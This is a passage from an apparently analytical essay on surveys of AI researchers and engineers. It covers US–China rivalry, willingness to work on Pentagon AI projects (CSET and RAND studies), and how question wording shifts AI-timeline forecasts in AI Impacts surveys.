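Distrust still matters, because if Judith thought an American victory and a Chinese one equally good, G would be zero and this argument for hurrying would fail. Her rating makes a geopolitical motive more plausible, but it doesn't show that she has one.

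Some AI researchers may want neither country to win. Those surveyed by Zhang and colleagues trusted an intergovernmental research organisation 1.14 points more than the US government, about twice the gap between the US and Chinese governments. Even among American-educated researchers, who trusted the Chinese government least, the intergovernmental body's lead over the US government was slightly larger than the US government's lead over the Chinese one. The steps on a trust scale may not all be equal, so "twice" is only a rough guide. But someone with these opinions might well prefer a joint international project to a national victory. They might also think such a project will never happen, and reluctantly support the United States as the next best thing. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask respondents which of these views they held.

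People can also distrust a government and still work happily with its citizens. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). In AI safety, China has been American researchers' largest source of foreign co-authors since 2017, when it overtook the UK, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. Co-authorship is weak evidence about attitudes to national competition, since people may write together because they once shared a supervisor, but it does count against the idea that researchers treat everyone in the other country as an opponent.

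### Fear of authoritarian rulers

ESPAI included a question closer to a common argument for racing, that an authoritarian government would abuse advanced AI. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 published AI researchers how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-three percent said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and the same share said so about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Only false information (86 percent) and large-scale manipulation of public opinion (79 percent) worried more people.

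The scenario didn't name a country, so respondents may have been thinking of China, Russia, or a government that doesn't yet exist. Grace and colleagues also warn that a person might call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

Some may have been thinking of their own country. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts for work published in 2026, and democratic backsliding was among their main worries. They also feared that AI labs would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. Neither group is a sample of AI authors, but their answers show that informed people who worry about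 authoritarianism are not all worried about China. Someone who fears that rapid AI progress could turn a democracy authoritarian has a reason to want slower progress.

ESPAI's scenario was about rulers controlling their own populations. Even a respondent who had China in mind might see no reason for the United States to race, because a government can use AI to watch its citizens without having the world's best model. An American lead might therefore do little for people in China. It would matter more to someone who feared that China would use AI to dominate other countries.

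Zhang and colleagues' survey covered both abusive surveillance and US–China competition, so it gives a rough check on whether the two worries go together. The table shows the average importance that three groups gave to managing each issue.

| Country or region of first degree | AI-assisted surveillance | US–China competition |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2.81 | 1.59 |
| United States | 2.50 | 1.90 |
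| China | 2.10 | 2.26 |

The group that cared most about surveillance cared least about US–China competition, and vice versa. The groups were small, with only 17 Chinese-educated respondents answering the competition question, and their difference from American-educated respondents could be due to chance. The table also doesn't show whether the same individuals worried about both. Still, if fear of AI-powered repression were the main source of concern about the US–China race, groups more worried about surveillance should also be more worried about the race.

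### Researchers with ties to both countries

Competition between the United States and China puts many AI researchers in an awkward position because they have studied in one country and worked in the other. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports the views on moving abroad of the 524 AI authors in Zhang and colleagues' survey. The survey asked which of ten countries they had more than a 25 percent chance of moving to for work or study within three years. Among those living outside the United States, 58 percent chose it, compared with 35 percent for the UK.

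Among researchers with a first degree from China, 53 percent said they might move to China. At least that share of every group the team compared chose the United States, and respondents could choose both countries. Many researchers were therefore willing to consider working on either side of the supposed race, which suggests that they did not mainly want one side to win.

Their reasons for moving were mostly personal and professional. Ninety-one percent cared about professional opportunities, 79 percent about lifestyle and culture, 66 percent about the political climate and 60 percent about personal relationships. The survey didn't list helping a country take the lead in AI as a reason, so anyone with that motive would have had to write it under "other". "Political climate" could mean many things, including free speech or a friendlier attitude to foreigners.

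Of the respondents living in the United States, 69 percent said visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to good AI research there. They may have been worried about losing to China, or just about losing good doctoral students. Researchers may also expect a country to lead in science without wanting to move there. In a 2012 survey of readers of the journal *Nature*, cited by Zwetsloot and colleagues, more than 60 percent expected China to have the best physical and biological science by 2020, but only 8 percent said they would move there.

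The rivalry has affected some scientists of Chinese origin much more directly. In 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted around two dozen. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 65 percent worried about collaborating with China, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them.

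In the same survey, 89 percent said they wanted to contribute to US leadership in science and technology. Of the surveys discussed here, this one comes closest to measuring a wish to help one country stay ahead, and its respondents were people the US government had given reason to feel like suspects. But wanting US leadership in science doesn't necessarily mean wanting to beat China, and the respondents came from every field, with only a small share in AI.

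The survey also has weaknesses that could exaggerate both the fear and the loyalty. Xie and colleagues ran it for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an organisation that formed in response to the prosecution of an MIT professor. They had no complete list of Chinese-origin scientists, so they could not draw a random sample, and they warn that frightened people may have been more likely to answer. Scientists who fear investigation also have a reason to say they want to help America, even in an anonymous questionnaire.

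Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on more than 2.3 million papers to track scientists returning to China. By 2018 the annual number of early-career scientists returning was four to five times its 2005–2010 level, and by 2021 five to six times that level in most fields. The total was still very small compared with the number who stayed. China was also offering more money and prestige, so the China Initiative can't explain all of the increase.

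In these answers, rivalry between the United States and China mainly made people cautious. Faculty in engineering and computer science were especially likely to consider avoiding federal grants, because they were more afraid of doing research than other faculty were. Treating science as a contest may therefore slow down some of the scientists a government needs in order to win.

There is much less evidence from people working in China. Only 21 of the 524 AI authors in Zhang and colleagues' survey lived there, too few to say much about the country's researchers. For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by technical and policy leaders in both countries. They found people in each country who worried about AI systems escaping human control and about an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates rapidly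 as AI improves itself. Public statements can show that a concern exists, but not how many researchers share it, and what experts say publicly may depend on what their government or employer will tolerate.

### Questions that would reveal a geopolitical motive

Asking researchers directly whether competition with China drives their work would be a poor way to find out. Some would say yes because national security sounds like a nobler reason for working long hours than share options. Others might sincerely believe it, even if news about China had never changed anything they did.

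It would be better to ask lab staff about a specific event: "In the past year, has your team brought forward a release or shortened a test because of something a Chinese developer did?" A follow-up question could cover American developers. If staff often changed their plans because of American rivals and hardly ever because of Chinese ones, commercial competition would be the more likely driver of the race. Confidentiality agreements might stop some staff from answering, but the rest would be describing something that had happened, which their colleagues could confirm.

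Researchers could also run a vignette experiment, which randomly gives people different versions of a short scenario. Everyone would read that their lab had a new model almost ready. One group would read that no rival was close, a second that a lab in San Francisco was three months behind, and a third that the lab three months behind was in Beijing. Everyone would then say how many weeks of safety testing they wanted before release. Suppose the average answers were eight weeks with no rival, six with the San Francisco rival and five with the Beijing one. Having any competitor would have reduced the testing people wanted by two weeks, and the competitor being Chinese would have reduced it by one more.

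None of the surveys discussed here included either question. CSET's respondents could choose a growing foreign threat as a reason to work on defence-funded projects, but most AI work at frontier labs is not defence-funded. The surveys show that many researchers distrust the Chinese government, but not whether this distrust makes any of them work faster.

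## Willingness to work on defence projects

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to build software that detects and classifies objects in images, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Press coverage of this and similar protests spread the belief that the technology industry had fallen out with the US Department of Defense. CSET and RAND each ran a survey to find out whether people with the skills the Pentagon wanted were unwilling to work with it.

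Aiken and colleagues cite two earlier results, but neither shows whether the respondents would work on defence projects themselves. In a small 2016 study, nearly 80 percent of technology and security-policy professionals rated collaboration between the two sides as poor or very poor. In a 2019 BuzzFeed News survey, 59 percent of tech workers agreed that technology companies should work with the US government on military projects. These results don't necessarily conflict, because people may think a relationship is going badly and still want it to continue.

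### How CSET's respondents felt

In the spring of 2020, CSET asked 140 AI professionals how they felt about working on an AI project funded by a Department of Defense grant or contract. Thirty-eight percent felt positive, 39 percent neutral and 24 percent negative (the total is 101 because of rounding). Few people felt strongly, and those who did were more often extremely positive than extremely negative.

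These figures can support opposite headlines. Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense — with caveats* (2020) reported that most AI experts were positive or neutral. That is accurate, since 77 percent were, but 63 percent were negative or neutral, so it would be just as accurate to report that most fell into that group.

Some neutral respondents may have weighed up defence work and found the arguments evenly balanced, but many had probably never thought about it. Respondents who knew little about the department tended to be neutral, and 59 percent of those asked were not at all familiar with any specific defence-funded AI project. Only 17 percent said they always knew who was paying for the projects they worked on, so some may already have done defence-funded work unknowingly. According to federal contract data, 63 percent of respondents worked for a company that had held a defence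 contract since 2015, and their views did not differ from those of other respondents. Only people who knew that they had worked for such an employer were more positive. Aiken and colleagues suggest that a contract changes the opinions only of people who are aware of it.

People with such loosely held views may give different answers depending on the details of the work. When CSET asked 133 people what would make them more willing to take it on, a majority chose funding restricted to basic research. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) question whether that restriction should reassure anyone. They are AI researchers who want their colleagues to refuse military funding where they can. Drawing on an analysis of Pentagon grant calls from 2007 to 2023, they argue that the "basic research" label helps scientists feel morally comfortable with the funding, while the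 department favours proposals that suit its objectives and sometimes asks applicants to train students for the defence workforce. If they are right, some of CSET's respondents were willing to do basic research partly because they misunderstood what the Pentagon wanted from it.

### What put people off

CSET showed 76 people a list of possible downsides and asked which ones they personally found most compelling. The most common choice was discomfort with how the department might use their work, and most of those who chose it and ranked their choices put it first. Practical annoyances came next, including paperwork, security clearances, under-resourced projects and limits on publishing. Fewer people chose disagreement with the department's mission, negative reactions from peers or low-prestige work.

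Respondents had already answered a similar question in their own words, and 59 percent of the answers concerned harm. Some wrote about death in general terms. Others named autonomous weapons, mass surveillance or officials who didn't understand what AI can do. Seven people said there was no convincing reason to refuse the work.

Among the 34 people who felt positive about defence work, a minority were uncomfortable with how the work might be used, but only one disagreed with the mission. These objections are different, since an engineer can believe that her country needs armed forces and still not trust them with her image-recognition software.

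The 17 people who felt negative about defence projects overwhelmingly chose discomfort with how their work would be used, and only one of them (6 percent) chose security clearances or thin resources. Those complaints came mainly from people who were willing to do the work anyway. If the Pentagon cut the paperwork and raised the budgets, it would therefore please people already inclined to say yes but do little to win over the others.

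Few respondents chose low prestige or peers' reactions, which suggests that AI professionals don't avoid the military to protect their reputations. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people seldom like to admit that they care what colleagues think. Some of the complaints about publishing may also reflect concern for reputation, since a researcher who can't publish a result gets no public credit for it, but they could also reflect a belief that science should be open. Either motive could explain why one respondent wrote that they would work only on open-source projects.

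If people mainly worry about how their work will be used, promises about its use might reassure them. Just over 40 percent of respondents said that stronger commitments from the department on safety and security, or on privacy and bias, would make them more willing to work on its projects. The department had adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, weeks before the survey began, but 67 percent of respondents were not at all familiar with them. When CSET gave people a link to the principles and asked whether they made a difference, over half said no, and almost all the others said they were now more willing. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, suggested that Project Maven might have turned out differently if the principles had existed when it started. That is possible, but Google employees who had just discovered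 their company's work on Maven had more reason to doubt the department's word than the survey's respondents did.

### Five versions of a contract

General feelings about "defence work" are hard to interpret because one respondent may be picturing a hospital database and another a drone. Aiken and colleagues therefore ran a vignette experiment, in which they randomly assigned each respondent one of five descriptions of a defence contract and asked how willing that person would be to work on the project. In every description, the respondent's own company had relevant expertise and was considering a bid.

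| Contract | Project as described | People who read it |
|---|---|---|
| US humanitarian | Machine learning to help predict extreme weather, for US disaster relief | 21 |
| Global humanitarian | The same forecasting, with US allies, for disaster relief worldwide | 26 |
| US battlefield | Augmented reality headsets to make soldiers more effective, for US combat efforts | 19 |
| Global battlefield | The same headsets, with US allies, for global security | 27 |
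| Back office | Machine learning to improve the department's own administration | 25 |

Across all five versions, 64 percent of people were willing to work on the project and 41 percent were very willing. Willingness was highest for US disaster relief, at 86 percent. It was 81 percent for global disaster relief and only 42 percent for the US battlefield project. The overall figure implies that about 55 percent of people in the other two groups combined were willing.

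On average, people were significantly more willing to do humanitarian work than battlefield or back-office work. The back-office result is slightly surprising, because hardly anyone can object morally to better administration. Perhaps some people found the project boring, or thought that a better-run army would also fight better.

Whether a project served the United States alone or was shared with allies made no significant difference. Yet when CSET asked respondents in the same survey what would make them more willing to do defence work, they most often chose the "ability to provide global benefit (e.g., humanitarian relief)". Aiken and colleagues think the wording explains the conflict. That option combined a global project with a humanitarian one, and respondents probably liked the humanitarian part. The experiment varied the two features separately, so CSET could tell which one mattered.

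The survey also asked what people would do if their employer bid for the contract they had read about. Across all versions of the contract, 36 percent would express interest in joining the project, 24 percent would do nothing and 20 percent would avoid working on it. Avoidance was the most common response to the battlefield contracts. Very few people considered resigning, joining a protest or speaking out publicly. Zhang and colleagues had asked a similar question of AI researchers who opposed a military use of AI, and avoiding the project was also their most common answer. A company that hears no protest about a military contract may therefore still have many engineers quietly asking to join other teams.

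### What forty people can establish

The experiment's most striking result, a 44-point gap between US disaster relief and the US battlefield project, comes from only 40 people. Eighteen of 21 said yes to disaster relief, and eight of 19 said yes to the battlefield project. With groups this small, chance could have put a few more enthusiasts in one than in the other.

A confidence interval shows how much room to leave for that luck. Call the two shares p₁ and p₂, and the sizes of the two groups n₁ and n₂. An approximate 95 percent margin for the gap is

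1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Putting in CSET's figures gives

1.96 × √( 0.86 × 0.14/21 + 0.42 × 0.58/19 ) ≈ 0.27

The interval therefore runs from roughly 17 to 71 points (44 ± 27). If CSET repeated the experiment many times with new groups of similar people, about 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the true gap.

The whole interval is above zero, so the kind of project very probably did matter to people like these. An exact test, which doesn't rely on the approximation, also supports this. If the two descriptions had been equally attractive, random assignment would have produced a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The evidence is even stronger when the US and global versions are combined, with 47 people in the humanitarian groups and 46 in the battlefield groups.

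The size of the gap is much less certain. If it is 17 points, most people who would work on disaster relief would also do battlefield work, but if it is 71, most of them wouldn't. The US battlefield group had only 19 people, so each accounts for more than five percentage points. If two of them had changed their answers from no to yes, a slim majority would have been willing to do battlefield work. The group is too small for its 42 percent figure to be treated as a figure for the industry.

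Small groups also make it easy to miss a real difference. The five-point gap between US and global disaster relief has a margin of error of about 21 points, so the true gap could be anything from 16 points in favour of the global project to 26 in favour of the American one. Respondents may therefore have quite a strong preference for helping their own country, even though the difference was not statistically significant.

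Narrowing the main interval to plus or minus ten points would take about 140 people in each group, or 700 across the five groups. At the 4 percent response rate in CSET's report, the researchers would have to invite 17,500 people.

Random assignment helps with nonresponse bias, which affects the rest of the survey. If people who are comfortable with the military were more likely to reply, every percentage in the experiment would probably be too high. But these people were equally likely to read any of the five descriptions, so the gap between the projects might still be about right. It would be wrong only if the people who didn't reply also cared more, or less, about the difference between disaster relief and combat than those who did.

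A larger sample wouldn't show exactly what people were reacting to, because the two projects differ in technology as well as purpose. One involves weather forecasting and the other augmented reality headsets, and an engineer might support the army but think headsets are a waste of money. A survey could isolate the effect of purpose by using the same technology in both projects, such as image recognition that finds either flood survivors or enemy vehicles. Headsets also aren't weapons, so the result is weak evidence of how many people would build weapons.

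### Whether a foreign threat changes minds

CSET's list of things that might make people more willing to do defence work also included an increased threat to the United States from foreign adversaries. This is the closest its survey comes to measuring a geopolitical motive. Of the 53 people who already felt positive about defence work, 40 percent chose this option, compared with 9 percent (three people) of the 33 who felt negative. The 31-point gap has a confidence interval of roughly 15 to 47 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

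Of the 33 people who felt negative, 15 (45 percent) said that they would be more willing to work on projects with administrative or other non-combat uses, compared with 25 percent of those who felt positive. Only three of the 33 said that a greater threat would make them more willing.

Of every 100 AI professionals in CSET's survey, 38 felt positive about defence work and 24 felt negative. If all of them came to believe that the threat from China had grown, about 15 of the 38 would become more willing to do such work, compared with about two of the 24. Within these two groups, most of those who became more willing would be people who were already likely to say yes.

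This might happen because people who think of the armed forces as protection probably felt positive about defence work partly for that reason, and a greater threat strengthens that reason. Someone who feels uneasy about how the military will use her software doesn't have it to begin with, and the speech might even make her less willing if she expects a more threatened country to use its weapons more freely.

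The case is weaker for the 39 people who felt neutral. Aiken and colleagues compare only the positive and negative groups, which leaves out neutral people, who may be the easiest to persuade. The question also asked people to predict their own reactions, which is difficult. Respondents in spring 2020 were imagining an unspecified threat from an unspecified country, two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. And "more willing" could mean anything from accepting a job they would otherwise have refused to feeling slightly better about one they would have taken anyway.

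Evidence from the general public suggests that threats can win over some people who were not already convinced. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults, of whom 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 percent opposed it. Support rose to 53 percent if another country was building such weapons. But a member of the public gives up nothing by approving of weapons that somebody else will build, whereas CSET asked people to consider working on a defence project themselves.

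### RAND's survey of software engineers

RAND's study, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, was larger and included more direct questions about weapons. Between December 2020 and April 2021, 1,178 software engineers and other technical staff responded to its survey. RAND compared employees of three large Silicon Valley companies, employees of traditional defence contractors, and graduates of universities with top-ranked computer science departments. The contractors' engineers are a useful comparison group because they had already chosen to work for military suppliers.

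RAND asked respondents how comfortable they were with various ways the US military might use AI. The scenarios differed in their distance from the battlefield, destructiveness and degree of human oversight. According to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compares the two surveys, respondents were overwhelmingly comfortable with protective uses and uses away from the battlefield. These included auditing financial transactions, helping in natural disasters, planning supplies for the battlefield and intercepting unmanned weapons by force. The last of these is plainly military and involves destroying something, but the target is a machine.

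Respondents grew less comfortable as the scenarios came closer to killing people. Many were concerned about AI that recommends lethal force but leaves the decision to a human, and 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force without supervision. *AI for Military Uses*, an article on the security news site iHLS about RAND's findings, reports that about a third of respondents from the three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. That minority is large enough to matter to managers, but much smaller than the talk of a rift would suggest.

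*Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* (Edwards, 2022) reports that almost 20 percent of the defence contractors' engineers had served in the US armed forces, compared with less than 2 percent of the Silicon Valley respondents. Despite this difference, more than two-thirds of each group considered cyberattacks a critical threat to the United States, and more than three-quarters of each regarded China and Russia as serious threats. Nearly 90 percent of participants thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against foreign aggression.

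At least 46 percent of RAND's respondents both saw China and Russia as serious threats and were uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force. More than 75 percent held the first view and 71 percent held the second, so if everyone answered both questions, the overlap must be at least 75 + 71 − 100 = 46 percent. These answers rule out one simple explanation of why engineers refuse military work, that they don't believe their country has enemies.

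RAND's result fits CSET's finding on foreign threats. Most engineers already regarded China as a serious threat, so hearing it again would not be news to many of them. The disagreement was about which responses were acceptable, and a survey that asked only how dangerous China is would not show it.

### How much the two surveys agree

CSET and RAND both found that most survey respondents did not object in principle to military AI, that a minority objected strongly, and that acceptance depended on what the technology would do. Disaster relief was popular in both surveys, while lethal uses and battlefield projects were the least popular.

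The two surveys measured different things, though. RAND asked about comfort with the military's use of AI, while CSET asked about willingness to work on it. CSET's comparison describes this willingness as behaviour, which goes too far because respondents only said what they would do about a hypothetical contract. Still, willingness is more demanding than comfort, because people can be comfortable with the military using AI without wanting to work on it themselves. So although a third of Silicon Valley respondents were uncomfortable with lethal uses, the other two-thirds wouldn't necessarily agree to work on them.

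The agreement between the CSET and RAND surveys is less convincing because they share some weaknesses that could have led to the same errors. Both had low response rates. CSET puts RAND's at 1.1 percent and its own at 1.4 percent, instead of the 4 percent in its original report. The surveys were also not entirely independent, since James Ryseff and Eric Landree, who led RAND's study, were among the people who gave CSET feedback on its questionnaire.

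RAND's invitations may have affected who replied. The draft in RAND's *Reminder Emails* said the survey was about ethical issues in the Department of Defense's use of AI and was funded by the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Office of Net Assessment, another Pentagon office, shared the cost, according to the Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*. The invitation may have put off engineers who refuse to deal with the Pentagon, but the mention of ethics may have attracted those who worry about autonomous weapons, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

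The sampling plan made self-selection more likely. In the Department of Defense's *Exploring Views about the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, written before the fieldwork, RAND proposed to recruit people through emails and targeted advertisements on sites such as LinkedIn. It expected about 10 percent to respond and hoped that engineers' interest in the topic would raise that rate. The plan also understated the sampling error by giving a margin of five points for a group of 100 people. That figure is the standard error, and the usual 95 percent margin is about ten points.

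Hundreds of engineers told RAND that they were comfortable with many military uses of AI, including some at the companies thought to be most at odds with the Pentagon. Their answers suggest that the industry is not united against working with the military.

### After the labs signed military contracts

RAND finished its fieldwork in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The potential value of the Department of Defense's AI-related spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023. In July 2025 the department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts for AI work worth up to $200 million, Axios reported. According to Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, technology companies used to keep their military work as quiet as they could and now announce it, although some of their employees still protest.

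No newer survey seems to have asked AI professionals or frontier-lab staff whether they would do defence work. Recent surveys on military AI have covered other groups. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national-security practitioners about the opportunities and risks of using advanced AI in areas such as intelligence and cybersecurity. These practitioners may use AI systems or advise on them, but most don't train the models.

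In February 2026, as the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic with ultimatums, Morning Consult polled 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. Most respondents thought technology companies should be allowed to set limits on their products, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was roughly about what had worried CSET's respondents most, how the military would use the technology. But a poll of the public can't show whether Anthropic's engineers agreed with their employer, or whether staff at other labs wished theirs would do the same.

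The 2020 answers may no longer hold. Researchers may have become more willing to work on defence projects as military contracts became normal and Russia's invasion of Ukraine made defence look more urgent. But people who joined a lab because they were worried about dangerous AI may have become less willing after the lab signed a contract with the Pentagon.

The decision has also changed. CSET asked about separate projects, so an engineer who disliked the battlefield headsets could ask to work on something else. A frontier lab can sell the military the same general-purpose model it sells to everyone, perhaps with some adjustments. If the lab signs a defence contract, an engineer who trains that model may never join a defence project, but the Pentagon will benefit whenever she improves it. Many of CSET's respondents would have changed teams, but that wouldn't stop the military from using her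 work. She could try to persuade the lab to restrict how the military uses the model, or resign, which hardly any of CSET's respondents said they would consider.

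## How the wording of a question changes the answer

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question when the thing asked about stays the same. In CSET's survey, most people who read about a disaster-relief contract were willing to work on it, while fewer than half of those who read about battlefield headsets for American soldiers were. The two groups judged different projects, so the gap between their answers does not show a framing effect.

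Suppose researchers ask half the engineers at a lab whether it should allow staff to publish their results, and ask the other half whether it should forbid this. Everyone must answer yes or no. If 40 percent of the first half say the lab should allow it, we would expect about 60 percent of the other half to say the lab should forbid it. If only 35 percent do, the wording has changed the answers. But if the second question had been about publishing models instead of results, the gap might exist because the engineers feel differently about the two.

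### Every task or every occupation

It is often hard to tell a framing effect from a real difference, as with the largest discrepancy in ESPAI. AI Impacts randomly assigned AI researchers to one of two questions about when machines would outperform people at everything. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. In both cases, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

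In 2023, Grace and colleagues combined 1,714 answers about when machines could outperform people at every task, and got a 50 percent chance by 2047. When they combined 774 answers about when every occupation could be fully automated, the 50 percent date was 2116. The table shows the 50 percent dates from all four rounds, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

| Round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
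|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The order of the dates is even stranger than the size of the gap. If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. For any year y, it follows that

P(every occupation by y) ≥ P(every task by y)

The date for occupations should therefore be the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. Instead, AI authors put it decades later.

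Because the assignment was random, the occupation question didn't go to an unusually sceptical group of people. The gap has appeared in every round, so chance is also an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes it. If respondents understood the two questions as describing the same event, the gap is a framing effect. But some may think an occupation involves more than its tasks. A hospital might have a machine for every procedure a surgeon performs and still need someone to decide which patient to operate on. Respondents who don't count that decision as a task would see the two questions as describing different events.

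The two questions also came with different instructions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so someone who expects a world war might give a later date for occupations. The people asked about occupations first predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may have led them to give later dates.

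Respondents may also have misread the question. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, although ESPAI's definition explicitly excludes deployment. Language models drafted most of that review, and the error remained after human researchers checked the facts. An AI researcher hurrying through a fifteen-minute questionnaire could easily make the same mistake.

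AI Impacts could test some of these explanations in its next round. It could add the instruction about disruption for a random half of the people asked about occupations, and separately remove the preliminary questions about jobs for a random half. If removing those questions brought the date forward from 2116 to 2070, they would account for 46 years of the 69-year gap. Until someone runs such a test, politicians can accurately quote the same survey for 2042 to support urgent action or for 2098 to oppose it.

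### A year or a probability

ESPAI, which asks about the same events in two formats, has a clearer framing effect. Half the respondents say in how many years an event will have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of having happened, which AI Impacts calls the "fixed-probabilities" framing. The other half get the "fixed-years" framing and give the chance that the event will have happened within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Each respondent gets one format throughout.

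In 2023, people asked for a number of years put a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Judith, the invented engineer, might give a 50 percent chance within 17 years when asked for years, but only a 35 percent chance within 20 years when asked for a probability. These answers contradict each other, because the chance can't fall as the period gets longer. She might never notice, because she would be asked only one of the two questions.

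The combined forecast became 13 years sooner between 2022 and 2023, a smaller change than the 17-year gap between the formats. The change is still meaningful because Grace and colleagues used both formats in both years, and even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37. Answers to a question can therefore show which way opinion is moving even if the dates are unreliable. The same would be true of a question about race pressure if researchers repeated it every year without changing the wording.

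The published date also depends on how the answers are analysed. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The choice of curve matters especially for distant dates, because a respondent who gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years gave no direct answer about year 93, when the 2023 forecast for occupations reached 50 percent.

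Researchers sometimes change a question when they report its results. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, objected that the institute had presented one result as a probability when the question had not asked for one. Respondents had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI, and their average answer was 23 percent. An expert who was certain that most of the panel would choose another scenario could still answer 23 percent, so the figure is not the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its report.

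Wording doesn't always matter this much. In 2023, 47 percent of the AI authors asked gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. When a different group read a version that named human inability to control AI as the cause, the share was 51 percent. It should have been no higher, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, but the four-point difference could be due to chance. In a third version, limited to the next hundred years, the share was 41 percent. All three figures give roughly the same impression of AI authors' opinions, unlike the dates 2047 and 2116.

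### Reasons in their own words and reasons from a list

CSET's survey shows how a question's format can affect conclusions about motives. Aiken and colleagues first asked AI professionals to write down the most convincing reason for working on a Pentagon AI contract. About 65 percent mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and 40 percent mentioned research opportunities or funding. The same people then saw a list of benefits and ticked all those they found personally compelling. They chose interesting problems most often, followed by access to unique resources. Just under half chose civic duty, and a similar share chose the chance to influence the Pentagon.

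A recruiter who read only the written answers might appeal to patriotism, while one who read only the ticked boxes might advertise difficult problems and unusual data. Someone studying the AI race could make the same mistake by concluding from the written answers alone that AI professionals want to protect their country, or from the ticked boxes alone that they are mainly curious.

Aiken and colleagues offer two explanations. The list may have left out some ways of doing good, since people had written about advancing science and doing research with a real impact, and neither was an option. If so, the list understates how much people care about doing good. Or people may think of doing good first, then find other benefits more compelling when reminded of them. In that case, the written answers understate the appeal of the work itself.

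The two questions differed in meaning as well as format. A "most convincing" reason could be the best argument a respondent has heard, while a "personally compelling" benefit is one that appeals to them. For example, a respondent might think national defence is the best argument for a military contract but be tempted mainly by the chance to work with drones.

The 65 percent also depends on how Aiken and colleagues sorted the answers. They counted "basic research with wider positive impact" as doing good, and "cutting-edge research" as a research or funding opportunity. Another team might have put both in the second category, which would have narrowed the gap between the two motives.

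The ranking on the list has a similar problem because doing good could be spread over several options. The share of respondents who ticked civic duty, influencing the department or both could be anywhere from just under half, if everyone who ticked the first also ticked the second, to nearly everyone, if nobody ticked both. "Interesting problems" could be the most popular single option even if more people ticked at least one box about doing good. To compare the motives, we would need to know how many people ticked at least one box of each kind.

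Worries about harm or misuse ranked first among the drawbacks, both when people answered in their own words and when they chose from a list. CSET's evidence about why people refuse defence work is therefore stronger than its evidence about why they accept it.

### Two meanings of "global"

Making a defence project global had no significant effect in CSET's experiment, even though "global benefit" was the most popular incentive on the survey's list. Aiken and colleagues attribute this to the list's mention of humanitarian relief, but the word "global" also changed meaning. On the list it described who would benefit, while the global projects in the experiment were collaborations with US allies, and one project supplied headsets for "global security". Someone who wants to help disaster victims may have no interest in helping a military alliance. Relatively few people chose the list's separate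 option for projects done with US allies, so the two results agree if people in the experiment took "global" to mean "with allies".

### What the word "race" adds

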